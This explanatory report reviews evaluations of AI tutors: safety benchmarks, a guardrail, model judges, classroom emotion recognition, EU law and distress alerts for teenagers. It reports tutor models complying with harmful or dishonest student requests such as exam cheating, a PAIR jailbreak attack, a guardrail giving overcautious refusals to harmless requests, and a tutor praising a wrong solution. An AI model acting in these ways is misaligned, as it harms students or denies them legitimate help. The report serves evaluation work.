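SafeTutors mostly measures bad teaching. *EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether a model playing a teacher would help with something dangerous or dishonest. It covered 14 models from 2024 and 2025.

The first part of the test has 2,636 multiple-choice questions. The model reads about a student's situation, sees several possible teacher replies and has to select all the good ones. The teacher in the bad replies is incompetent, offensive or lazy. A selection earns one point if it is complete and correct, half a point if it only misses some good replies, and no points if it includes a bad one. Claude 3.7 had the highest average score, 0.77. The models made the most errors on questions about emotional support (44.7 percent) and the fewest on personalised study advice (24.4 percent). These scores measure how well a model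 recognises good teaching, which is easier than producing it in its own words.

Each of the 801 prompts in the second part gives the model a teacher's identity and a mistaken belief that would justify helping, followed by a harmful request from a student. Five of the 14 models complied with more than 70 percent of the requests, and only Claude 3.7 complied with fewer than 40 percent. The models were most vulnerable to requests involving academic misconduct, such as ghostwriting or cheating during an exam. Model size was again a poor predictor of compliance. In the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 60 percent of the requests, the 32-billion model with 75 percent and the 235-billion model with 70 percent.

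Those figures would not transfer directly to a school product, where they would be alarming, because the mistaken belief is part of the standing instructions. In a school product, the supplier writes those instructions and a student normally can't edit them. The results apply more closely to a student who opens a general chatbot at home and tells it what part to play.

*EGS* (Fei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same 801 prompts to evaluate a guardrail, also called EGS, that a supplier adds to a tutor. Its results therefore show how much harm a filter can remove but give little evidence of how well any tutor teaches. EGS first screens the student's message for severe keywords, and a small classifier then estimates the probability that the message is harmful. Messages scoring 4 percent or less go straight to the tutor, and EGS blocks those above 92 percent. For messages in between, it adds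 instructions suited to the topic, such as to explain the danger and offer a safe alternative. Another classifier checks the tutor's reply in blocks of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and stops the reply if a block looks harmful.

The guardrail helped recent models as well as older ones. On EduGuardBench, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.74 to 0.93 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.63 to 0.93 on a measure that penalises both missed harmful requests and false alarms. Fei and colleagues also tested an automated attack called PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. The attack succeeded in 74 percent of cases against an unprotected Qwen2.5 model and in 6 percent with EGS in place.

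Fei and colleagues' example of a good intervention shows how protection can make a model less helpful. A user asks for some urban horror stories. The unprotected model tells a few, while the protected one warns that such stories may cause anxiety or disturb sleep, and suggests talking to a trusted adult if the user has been feeling stressed. Fei and colleagues consider this reply appropriate for adolescents, but a fifteen-year-old with a creative writing assignment would probably find it useless.

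### TutorBench and newer models

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) measures teaching skill directly. Subject experts at the data company Scale AI wrote 1,490 tutoring situations in six science, mathematics and computing subjects. In each, the model must adapt an explanation, give feedback on a student's work or write a hint. More than half include images, such as a photograph of handwritten working.

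Each situation has its own list of 3 to 39 pass-or-fail criteria. A model earns five points for meeting a critical criterion and one for meeting any other. It loses five for a serious mistake, such as revealing the final answer when the task calls for a hint. Its score is its total divided by the maximum possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 55.7 percent.

The researchers tried every candidate situation on five leading models and kept only those on which at least three scored below 50 percent. The test is good for telling strong models apart, but this selection made it hard, so the result doesn't mean the model would fail almost half of ordinary students.

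Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard has added models up to spring 2026.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest thinking setting | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.1% |

Muse Spark scored far higher than the other models, but most of the others' scores have barely changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than the Gemini model it followed. A supplier that switches to a newer model can't assume that its tutor will teach better. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how slightly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, support students with challenging behaviour. It uses their developers' default settings, so it too tests the underlying model without whatever a supplier has built around it.

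TutorBench can also penalise good tutoring. OpenAI's study mode, a version of ChatGPT that guides students through a problem, scored 46.9 percent, against 55.3 percent for GPT-5 without it. Study mode often gives part of an explanation and ends with a question to the student. TutorBench scores only one reply, so anything left for the next turn counts as missing. Srinivasa and colleagues recognise the problem and keep study mode off the main ranking. They also found real weaknesses in study mode, which in one case praised a student's wrong solution as sound.

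A supplier learns more from a test that resembles its own product. *CSTutorBench* (2026) covers a single task, in which students in grades 6 to 8 program a virtual underwater robot. The model receives the full history of each student's attempts. A good score is better evidence about tutoring that exercise than a score on any of the broader tests, but it isn't evidence about tutoring essay writing.

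### How far to trust a model that marks

EduGuardBench produced 11,214 written replies, too many for a small research team to mark by hand. Nearly all tests in this area use language models as judges, and the reliability of these judges depends a lot on the kind of judgement required.

TutorBench gave its judge, Claude Sonnet 4, narrow yes-or-no questions. On a sample of 250 situations, the model agreed with human experts 78 percent of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with one another (75 percent). This is a reasonable argument for using the judge on this task, though it also shows that experts disagree about a quarter of the time even when the criteria are specific. *MMTutorBench* (2025), a test of mathematics tutoring with images, similarly gives its judge a separate marking scheme for each problem, to reduce the bias and inconsistency of general criteria.

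Jiang and colleagues compared several judges on 200 replies that people had labelled and chose DeepSeek-V3, whose kappa with the human labels was 0.88 for harmfulness. For each reply, they took the majority of nine verdicts from this model. Repetition reduces random variation, but if DeepSeek-V3 misjudges a kind of reply, it will probably do so all nine times. DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the 14 models under test, so it judged its own replies.

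In SafeTutors, the kappa of 0.76 measures agreement between the two doctoral students. It shows that trained people can apply the definitions, but not how often the three judging models agreed with the students.

Fei and colleagues tested their guardrail on the harmful EduGuardBench prompts and scored the replies in two ways. One judge classified 98 percent of the replies as refusals that explained the danger and offered an alternative. A stricter judge found a clear refusal in only 64 percent and gave 36 percent the worst possible score. A reply that declines to write an essay but then gives a detailed plan for one might pass with the first judge and fail with the second. Some replies may also have contained harmful content that the first judge missed. A supplier could truthfully advertise either number, and someone would have to read the replies to tell which is more accurate.

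Some of the model judges in Pisan's and Kadir's tests of output checks also raised false alarms, and others missed leaks. Suppliers should therefore have people check a random sample of replies, including ones the judge passed, because checking only the flagged replies would reveal the false alarms but not the missed leaks.

### How far to trust a simulated student

A scripted student can't react to the tutor. In the SafeTutors conversation about socks, the student demands the answer in the fourth message even if the tutor asks a helpful question after the third. Every model therefore faces the same pressure, which is useful for comparing them. But SafeTutors also reports how often students learned more over a conversation, with scores between 5.5 and 13.1 percent. The judge looked for improvement in the student's messages, which the researchers had written before any tutor replied, so no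 tutor could have raised that score much by teaching well.

A language model can play the student and respond to the tutor, but it may simulate the wrong kind of student. In Zhao, Knežević and Käser's experiments, a tutor that rarely leaked answers to one simulated student leaked them in most conversations with another that had been trained to keep pushing for them.

*DeepTutor* (2026) tries to make simulated students more realistic by giving each one an educational background, a reason for studying and a list of topics that the student knows well, partly or not at all. It ties the gaps in the student's knowledge to a particular textbook or research paper, and human reviewers check that the profile is plausible. These profiles should help a supplier test whether a tutor adapts to what a student knows, but they don't establish that real students with the same gaps would write the same messages,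 or get bored or give up at the same point. Only trials with real students can settle that, and *MathTutorBench* says that its scores don't replace studies of learning.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a supplier has a perfect judge and realistic students, and its tutor gives no harmful reply in n tests. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

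(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the supplier can put the failure rate at no more than about 0.1 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but the supplier can't establish that from these tests. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound to about 0.16 percent.

If 0.1 percent of replies are harmful, a session of 20 replies has about a 2 percent chance (1 − 0.999²⁰) of containing at least one. If 450,000 students have one session each, about 8,900 sessions would contain a harmful reply. To bring that number down to 45, the supplier would need a bound of 0.0005 percent per reply, which would require about 600,000 tests with no harmful reply.

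A judge that misses failures weakens the bound further. If it catches only a tenth of them, as Kadir's panel did with leaks, 3,000 clean verdicts show only that the true failure rate is below about 1 percent. A judge that also wrongly flags one safe reply in 100 would produce about 30 flags in 3,000 tests of a flawless tutor, and people would have to read them all.

The calculation also assumes that each reply fails or succeeds independently of the others, which is not true in real use. Once a tutor has accepted a student's false claim, it is likely to build on that claim in later replies. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the 9 million replies in the example would include about 9,000 harmful ones. If these came in runs of five, they would affect about 1,800 sessions instead of 8,900, but the students in those sessions would have a much worse experience.

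Failures can also spread between students. If one student finds a message that gets past a tutor's safeguards, the whole class may have it within hours, so the school might see no failures for months and then hundreds in a day.

The tests are rarely independent either. A supplier can easily generate 3,000 items by rewording 100 situations, but if the tutor treats all the versions of a situation alike, the supplier has in effect run 100 tests, and the bound is 3 percent. Once the model changes, the old results also no longer count as tests of the product in use.

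Most importantly, the bound applies only to messages like those in the test. Suppose 1 percent of real messages come from students who write in a second language and mix in their first. A representative sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 such messages. Even if the tutor handled all 30 well, its failure rate for those students could be almost 10 percent. To reach the same 0.1 percent bound for them, the supplier would have to test the tutor on about 3,000 of their messages.

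## How AI systems read students' emotions and where they misread them

Suppose a student working on X + 4 = 20 has typed nothing for a minute. The student may be confused about what to do with the 4, bored because this kind of problem was easy last year, or frustrated after three wrong attempts. A good human tutor would respond differently in each case. It can be worth leaving a confused student alone for a while, because students often learn difficult material by working through their confusion. A bored student needs a harder or different problem, and a frustrated student may need a direct explanation before they give up.

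Software that tries to tell these states apart performs emotion recognition, which means inferring a person's feelings from face, voice, body signals, behaviour or text. Asking students how they feel would be simpler, but *Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students’ Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions* (2025) points out that students sometimes hide negative feelings on questionnaires because they fear criticism from teachers and parents, and that questionnaires miss how feelings change during a task. Cameras don't solve the first problem, because a student who hides boredom on a questionnaire can also hide it on camera.

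### What students feel while they work

Emotion research has concentrated on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, but a tutor mostly needs to recognise other states. *A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor* (D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser, 2011) averaged five studies of students using AutoTutor, a program that teaches subjects such as computer literacy and physics through conversation. The students were engaged in 24 percent of the observations, neutral in 19 percent, bored in 18 percent, confused in 17 percent and frustrated in 13 percent. Delight and surprise were rare. The studies were small (one had seven participants) and covered only university students in short sessions, so the shares could be quite different for twelve-year-olds doing homework.

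Software can look for these states in several kinds of signal, and each has innocent explanations that the software may not know about.

| Signal | What the software measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Muscle movements, such as a lowered brow | Students also scowl when they concentrate |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness and speed | A cold, an accent or a noisy room |
| Posture | Leaning, slumping and fidgeting | An uncomfortable chair or a physical disability |
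| Clicks and pauses | Time between answers, hint requests, repeated errors | The student left to answer the door |
| Words | What the student types or says | Politeness, sarcasm or a second language |

Clicks and pauses are the least intrusive of these to collect, because the tutor records them anyway. By 2018, according to *Expert Feature-Engineering vs. Deep Neural Networks*, researchers had used detectors of students' feelings and behaviour in over a dozen learning environments and found that the results predicted long-term learning. Such detectors are therefore useful even if some of their labels are wrong. For example, a detector might label a pattern of rushed answers "boredom" when the student is anxious, and the pattern could still predict a poor result in a later exam. But the label would be a bad basis for responding to the student's feelings.

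### From a slumped posture to a changed reply

The affect-sensitive version of AutoTutor is a good example of how a system reads students' emotions, because its designers documented every stage. It used separate detectors for the conversation, the student's posture and the student's face, and each estimated the probability that the student was bored, confused, frustrated or neutral.

The program then combined the estimates, giving more weight to a detector for the emotions it had identified well in past tests. Take two of the detectors, with invented numbers. The conversation detector puts confusion at 0.50 and boredom at 0.30, while the posture detector puts confusion at 0.30 and boredom at 0.55. If the conversation detector has weights of 0.6 for confusion and 0.5 for boredom, and the posture detector has weights of 0.3 and 0.6, the totals are:

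Confusion: 0.50 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.39

Boredom: 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.48

Boredom has the highest total. But the program also let evidence for one emotion raise the totals for related emotions, so some evidence of frustration would add to the total for confusion. An extra 0.10 from frustration would be enough to change the label from boredom to confusion. The tutor acted on the emotion with the highest total and on a measure of how confident the classification was.

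In the last stage, the tutor used fixed rules to choose a response based on five facts: the student's current emotion, the confidence in that label, the previous emotion, the student's general ability and the quality of the latest answer. If a generally strong student had just given a poor answer and seemed bored after being frustrated, the tutor might say that the topic was perhaps getting old and that it would help finish it. An on-screen character delivered the line with a matching facial expression and tone of voice. The responses always attributed the bad feeling to the material or the tutor, never to the student.

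The emotional label changed only this encouragement. The next hint or question still depended on what the student seemed to know, as in the ordinary AutoTutor. D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser suggest that a later version could give frustrated students more direct corrections and bored students a challenge or a game.

The detectors were right about half the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four states. The AutoTutor researchers judged accuracy against labels from people who watched recordings of the sessions, including the students themselves, other students and trained judges. The trained judges agreed with one another more than the untrained ones did, which suggests that people also find these states hard to see. Nobody can check the labels against what the students felt, so a detector's accuracy measures only how often it agrees with the judges.

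### Whom the affect-sensitive AutoTutor helped

D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues first reported an experiment with this system in *A Time for Emoting* (2010). They gave 84 learners a test on computer literacy, two half-hour sessions with either the affect-sensitive tutor or the regular one, and then another test. The questions required reasoning more than recall. The researchers measured each person's gain as a share of the possible improvement:

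gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A learner who went from 40 to 70 percent would have a gain of 0.5. The researchers also used the median score on the first test to split the learners into those who knew less and those who knew more.

In the first session, neither group learned more with the affect-sensitive tutor. In the second, the learners with less knowledge gained about 0.71 standard deviations more than similar learners with the regular tutor. They also did better on related topics that the tutor had not covered. A University of Memphis summary of the technology puts the improvement at about three-quarters of a letter grade. The learners who already knew more never benefited, and under some conditions the emotional support harmed them. D'Mello and colleagues concluded that support should wait until a student is having difficulty, and that a student who is doing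 fine may find sympathy irritating.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. Dividing 84 people by prior knowledge and by tutor leaves about 21 in each group, and the benefit appeared in one group in one session. The comparison also can't show that the benefit came from reading emotions. The regular tutor offered no emotional support, so the weaker students may have benefited from hearing that the material was hard, whether or not the tutor correctly identified how they felt. This seems quite possible, since the detectors were wrong half the time. A better comparison would have been a tutor that gave the same encouraging lines at random moments or after every few wrong answers.

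### What a face can and can't show

The strongest scientific challenge to emotion recognition is to systems that read faces, the kind companies have been keenest to sell. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for the common belief that a scowl means anger, a smile means happiness and so on. They asked whether people in a given emotional state usually make the expected expression (reliability), whether they make it mainly in that state (specificity), and whether the pattern holds across situations and cultures (generalizability).

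People make the face expected for an emotion more often than chance would predict, but the connection is weak. In one analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, the expected face appeared on average in only 19 percent of emotional episodes. Most studies did not report how often people made the same face without the emotion, so specificity is largely unknown. But people are known to make these faces for other reasons, such as smiling to show submission or scowling because they are confused or concentrating.

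Whether a teacher can trust an alert depends on both how often students scowl when they are frustrated and how often they scowl when they are not. Suppose students are frustrated 13 percent of the time, as in the AutoTutor studies, and that they scowl in 20 percent of those moments and in 10 percent of all others. Out of every 1,000 moments, students would scowl while frustrated in 26 and scowl while not frustrated in 87. Software that labelled every scowl as frustration would be wrong more than three times out of four, even if it recognised scowls perfectly.

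Barrett and colleagues focused on the six familiar emotions, but they say their conclusions apply to every category that scientists have studied. A later paper, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, supports this. Actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion, and they portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. When other people judged the photographs, their answers depended on whether they had also read the scenario. A camera over the blackboard records students' expressions without this kind of context, which a human teacher normally has from watching the lesson and perhaps the argument in the corridor before it.

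Some researchers accept much of this criticism and respond that software should use more than the face. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* summarises an article by Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner, published alongside the review, which argues that people express more than 20 emotions through face, voice and body together, in ways that vary with culture and situation, and that large-scale statistical modelling could map them. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* offers some support for looking beyond the face. It gives shame, which is surely common in classrooms, as an example of an emotion with a bodily expression but no facial one.

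Extra signals have brought only modest gains. D'Mello and Kory reviewed 30 studies that compared detectors using one signal with detectors using several, and the title of their 2012 paper, listed in LittleSis' *Sidney D'Mello*, begins "Consistent but Modest". AutoTutor combined three signals to reach 50 percent. Adding a pulse or blood pressure monitor might not make the readings reliable, since Barrett and colleagues note that blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same in anger. More sensors may bring the software's results closer to human judges' ratings, but they also record more of the child.

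### Cameras in Hangzhou and Hong Kong

Schools bought facial monitoring before the science was settled. In 2018, Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School in eastern China put cameras above the blackboard to monitor its pupils. Caixin Global's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019) reports that the system, made by the surveillance company Hikvision, sorted behaviour into six categories (reading, writing, listening, standing up, raising a hand and lying on the desk) and identified seven facial expressions. The system gave teachers an attentiveness score in real time, according to IAPP's *Facial-recognition technology used to monitor student engagement in Chinese school*.

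Radio Free Asia's *High School Students in Eastern China to Get Facial Monitoring in Class* cites a newspaper report that the teacher would admonish pupils whom the software rated as very inattentive or sleepy. According to the same report, the data could also help evaluate teachers, and the school planned to install the system in all its classrooms that summer. Teachers who knew the scores might count in their appraisals would have a reason to prefer lessons in which pupils looked attentive.

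After about a month, the vice principal told Reuters that behaviour had improved, ID Tech Wire reported. The claim is believable, but it is little evidence that the system reads emotions accurately. Moon reported in the South China Morning Post that one pupil no longer dared let his mind wander. Pupils who believe they are on camera will probably sit up straighter whether the software reads faces well, badly or not at all. To learn whether the readings were accurate and useful, the school would have had to compare them with an independent record of who was following the lesson, and compare later learning in classes with and without the system.

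IPVM's *Los Angeles Times Criticize Hikvision's Classroom Behavior Management System* quotes the newspaper calling the system unproven and reporting that neither pupils nor parents had been asked for consent. He Shanyun, an education researcher at Zhejiang University, told the newspaper that even if the system read faces accurately, it would still be unclear how expressions relate to learning. At another Chinese school, Caixin Global found that most pupils in one class did not know that a similar system from Hanwang was monitoring them. Pupils who don't know about a system can't complain that it has misjudged them, so the school loses one of its few ways to find errors.

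In Hong Kong, the startup Find Solution AI sold schools a learning platform called 4 Little Trees. CNN Business (2021) reported that at True Light College, the platform measured the movement of points on students' faces while they did tests and homework at home during the pandemic. The company's founder, Viola Lam, said it could make the virtual classroom as good as the real one or better. Testing her claim would require measuring what students learned as well as how their faces moved.

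It is unclear whether Hangzhou No. 11 extended its system as planned, or whether either school still uses its software. Interest in students' feelings has continued. The South China Morning Post's *AI mental health app helps Hong Kong students accentuate the positive* (2026) describes a trial of EmoCare, an AI app from the Education University of Hong Kong, with around 700 students from primary school to university. The app's stated purpose is to support students' mental health rather than to score their attention.

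### What an LLM tutor infers from typed words

Most LLM tutors receive text, not video of the student's face, and usually produce no emotional label. Anything the model infers about the student's mood shows only in its reply, which may be gentler, shorter or simpler than it would otherwise be. This makes misreadings hard for operators to find, because the log has no label to check and the only sign of an error may be an oddly cheerful reply.

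A student solving X + 4 = 20 answers X = 24. The tutor explains that subtracting 4 from both sides will leave X on its own, and asks whether that makes sense. The student writes "why would you subtract tho". The tutor gives a longer explanation, with a picture of a balanced scale. Four seconds later, the student writes "ok i get it now thanks".

The student probably wants the explanation to stop. Four seconds is too short to have read it, the message contains no mathematics, and the student's last question showed confusion. But the message is positive and polite, so a tutor that accepts it without considering the context will congratulate the student and move on. Even a careful reader can't be sure that the student is still confused, because some students do understand suddenly, and the tutor may not receive the time of each message.

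The tutor can ask for the first step in X + 7 = 15 instead of trying to decide what the student feels. If the student says to subtract 7, the thanks were probably sincere. If the student answers X = 22, they are still confused, and another long explanation is unlikely to help. This check takes one question. A supplier can also test it much more easily than emotional insight, because a person can read the log and see whether the tutor asked for evidence before moving on.

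Sarcasm is harder to recognise in text, which lacks tone of voice. "Great, another question, my favourite" could come from a student enjoying a joke or from one about to give up. Differences in culture and language create a similar problem. A student brought up to avoid contradicting a teacher may say out of courtesy that everything is clear, and a student writing in a second language may sound rude or flat without meaning to.

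Other facts about students don't appear in the conversation, so the model lacks them unless the supplier adds them. An AI tutor might guess from spelling that a student is eight years old when the student is fourteen and dyslexic. It might mistake long pauses for a lack of interest when the student types with one hand or is looking after a younger brother. A better model would make fewer of these mistakes on average, but it would still have to guess. A school could supply the year group or an approved accessibility setting. That solves part of the problem but gives up some of the student's privacy. It is probably safer than letting the model infer a disability from a child's writing and adjust the lesson without telling anyone.

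It is unclear how often current LLM tutors make these mistakes. EduGuardBench gives some indirect evidence, since models most often got its questions about emotional support wrong. They often chose badly even though the questions already described the student's situation, which left them much less of the problem to recognise for themselves.

Recognising a feeling and responding well to it are different skills, so a test of one doesn't measure the other. AutoTutor's sympathy could be unhelpful to strong students even when it had read them correctly, and a tutor that hasn't detected a student's frustration may still do the right thing by offering a simpler example after two wrong answers. Suppliers could test both skills by having the tutor record its guess at the student's state, asking a sample of students how they felt, and having teachers judge the replies separately. If the guesses were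 good but the replies poor, the supplier would need to change the tutor's teaching instructions, because better emotion recognition wouldn't help.

### The EU ban and its exception for text

The European Union has banned most emotion recognition in schools. Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban therefore applies to suppliers as well as schools. In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the article. A Commission official told reporters that the guidelines are not legally binding, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*.

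The Act's introductory text gives two kinds of reason for the ban. The first is scientific and rests on the same three weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues list: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability. The second is the imbalance of power between institutions and the people in them. Kupiec argues in *Teaching without emotions* that the second reason matters more, so even a perfectly accurate system should stay banned. This seems right about schools, since the pupil in Hangzhou had as much reason to feel watched whether or not the cameras identified his emotions correctly.

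The Commission reads the ban as limited to emotions inferred from biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The article doesn't mention biometric data, but the Act elsewhere defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from it, and the Commission wants the rules to have a similar scope. Under this reading, the ban covers a tutor inferring emotions from faces, voices, posture or the way someone types, but not from the content of written text.

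An EU school therefore couldn't use AutoTutor's face and posture detectors, but it could still use software that looks for frustration in what a student wrote. A tutor that accepts speech may analyse a transcript for signs of confusion but may not infer confusion from a shaky voice. It is less clear whether a tutor may infer emotions from pauses. Typing rhythm is biometric data under the guidelines, but a record that a student asked for three hints probably isn't.

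The Commission's examples settle several other cases:

- A school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest or attention, or to assess applicants for admission. Hangzhou's attentiveness score would almost certainly be illegal.
- A student may choose to use a language app with emotion recognition outside school, but a school may not require it.
- Software may track eye movements in an online exam to detect unauthorised material, but may not also infer anxiety.
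- Noting that someone is smiling is allowed, and concluding from the smile that the person is happy is not.
- Student actors or teachers may practise role-play with emotion recognition if the results can't affect their assessment.

The exceptions for medical use and safety are narrow. The medical exception covers only certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers only protection of life and health. Neither covers general monitoring of wellbeing or systems meant to detect depression or burnout among students. A school that relies on an exception has to show a specific need, consider less intrusive ways to meet it, and use the data only for that purpose.

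The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says it is unclear whether the ban covers a product that infers emotions only as a secondary function, and where emotion ends and mood begins. It also says the ban seems to leave out intentions, since the relevant article of the Act mentions only emotions. The Commission's guidelines say intentions are included, and Kupiec agrees. The disagreement matters for exam software that is claimed to detect an intent to cheat from a student's eyes.

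For LLM tutors, the largest gap in the ban is its treatment of text. If power is the main reason for the ban, a hidden note that a student "seems unmotivated" could do the same damage whether the software inferred it from a face or an essay. But there are reasons to permit inference from text. A tutor can hardly hold a conversation without responding to "I hate this and I'm stupid", and detecting such messages helps software alert an adult to a student in distress. England requires school products to detect negative emotional cues. Responding to a message in the moment is different, though, from keeping a label that a teacher may see next term.

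EU data protection law still applies to those labels. Kupiec notes that the law requires personal data to be accurate enough for its purpose, and that claims about inner feelings are very hard to verify. A school would have trouble defending a stored record that a child was bored on Tuesday, but could more easily defend one showing that the child got four equations wrong and asked to stop.

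## How tutors detect a student in distress and alert an adult

Some AI tutors, general chatbots and school monitoring programs scan what students write for signs of danger, such as a mention of self-harm, and alert an adult. This task is narrower than general emotion recognition because the software only has to detect a few serious messages, not boredom or confusion, but a mistake can do far more harm.

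### From the message to the adult

An alert system can detect distress only in the text it monitors. In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued Google over her conversations with its Gemini model on a school laptop. The Straits Times' *US parents sue Google after their teen daughter discussed suicidal thoughts* reports that, according to the complaint, she exchanged thousands of messages with Gemini over several months, many about depression and suicide. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT but not the AI features in Google's search engine, according to Khaleej Times' *Google sued after 13-year-old allegedly used AI search to plan suicide, funeral* (2026). The school's monitoring software eventually flagged a document about her funeral. El Observador's *Una adolescente en EEUU usó la computadora escolar para planear su suicidio*, which summarises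 reporting by Wired, says it is unclear whether such programs read conversations in the search feature.

If the software does read the message, a classifier estimates how likely it is to indicate danger and flags it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Classifiers can miss a student who only hints at a problem, and they can flag a joke or an essay about a novel. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes how Alongside, a wellbeing chatbot for American schools, asks the student whether the problem is real. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks about its severity, gives a hotline number and helps the student write a safety plan, while the system emails and texts school staff. If the student says it was a mistake, a clinician checks the chat within 24 hours. Asking the student removes many false alarms with little effort, but a frightened student who denies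 the problem may wait a day for help.

Other companies have a person review flagged messages before an alert is sent. OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, and that they aim to do so within an hour of the message (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A reviewer can recognise a short story that the classifier misclassified as a confession. But the reviewer doesn't know the student and may misjudge a real crisis, and waiting for review delays the alert.

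The alert then has to reach someone who will act on it. *Lawsuit Blames a School-Issued Chromebook for Student's Mental Health Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that in the North Carolina case, it went to a counselor who had left the school. The girl had worked on the funeral document around Valentine's Day, and her parents heard about it on 17 March. Her mother logged into her account and saw her writing a farewell letter, and her father intervened. These are the family's claims, which Google says it is reviewing. A better language model would not have fixed an out-of-date contact list, but a school could reduce this risk by naming two recipients and having the system contact someone else if neither opens the alert.

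Finally, the adult has to respond to the alert in a useful way. EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* (2026) describes a case in which one did. Around 7 p.m., Brittani Phillips, a school counselor in Florida, received a "severe" alert from Alongside about an eighth grader. She spent the evening on the phone with his mother and called the police. He is now in ninth grade and greets her in the hall.

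### ChatGPT for Teens and its missing alerts

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and learning features for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) presents it as help with learning outside the classroom. A parent who links an account to the teenager's can receive safety alerts, so a school learns of a crisis only if the family tells it.

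The most detailed outside test is *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 6 October by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that campaigns on children's online safety. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the product's launch and half after, and rated it an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

One experiment tested when a parent would get an alert. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as four teenagers who were suicidal, harming themselves or struggling with an eating disorder. Sessions lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and in every one the testers disclosed the problem explicitly. No parent account received an alert.

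Four alerts did arrive during the wider testing, all on accounts that had been in use for weeks. Before the launch, one 13-year-old's account sent 990 prompts, and psychiatrists had judged that 541 of them warranted a crisis resource. The account triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts, 251 of which met the same standard. It also triggered two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and no more came as the crisis messages continued.

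Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. But the older accounts had also sent hundreds of crisis messages, which gave them many more chances to trigger an alert, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

Some teenagers would trigger no alerts however well the system worked, because they had registered as adults. OpenAI says it can estimate age from how someone uses ChatGPT. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, in which they discussed middle school and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version.

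### OpenAI's reply and a better retest

OpenAI told the testers that alerts start only after a parent's and a teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours. It said in a statement to Marketplace that most of the tests may have ended before the parental controls were active, in which case those tests could not show whether alerts work as designed.

This is a serious objection to the main experiment. By the testers' count, some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours. Tom Siegel, who led the research, replied in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* that several had been linked for longer and still produced no alert. Neither side has said exactly how many. If there were four, getting no alerts would still be compatible with a system that alerts parents about half the time (0.5⁴ is about 6 percent). If a dozen accounts had all been active, the highest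 compatible alert rate would be about 22 percent.

The objection doesn't explain the three-day delay on an account that had been in use for weeks. The waiting period is also a weakness, since a parent may link accounts the same evening they become worried. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* now states that alerts may take up to a few hours to start, but the company added the waiting period to its help pages only after reviewing the testers' draft.

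The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests, Engadget reports. That makes the findings harder to dismiss as a hostile campaign, but it is also a reason for a second team to repeat the tests.

A decisive retest would start with accounts linked at least a day earlier, with OpenAI confirming that alerts were active on each. Testers would randomly give each account either no history or several weeks of ordinary homework chats, then run the same crisis conversations on both groups and wait at least another day. They would also run harmless conversations that resemble a crisis, such as a scene for a school play, to count false alarms. OpenAI's reviewers should not know which accounts were tests. OpenAI would then need to disclose when the classifier flagged each conversation, when a reviewer opened it and what the reviewer decided, so that testers could tell which step had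 failed. If 29 crisis accounts in a row produced an alert, the testers could be 95 percent confident that the system catches at least 90 percent of such cases.

### What ChatGPT told teenagers in crisis

The AI's reply matters even when alerts work, because it reaches the student first. Psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental health prompts needed a crisis resource, and the testers ran them on 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch.

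| Reply included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
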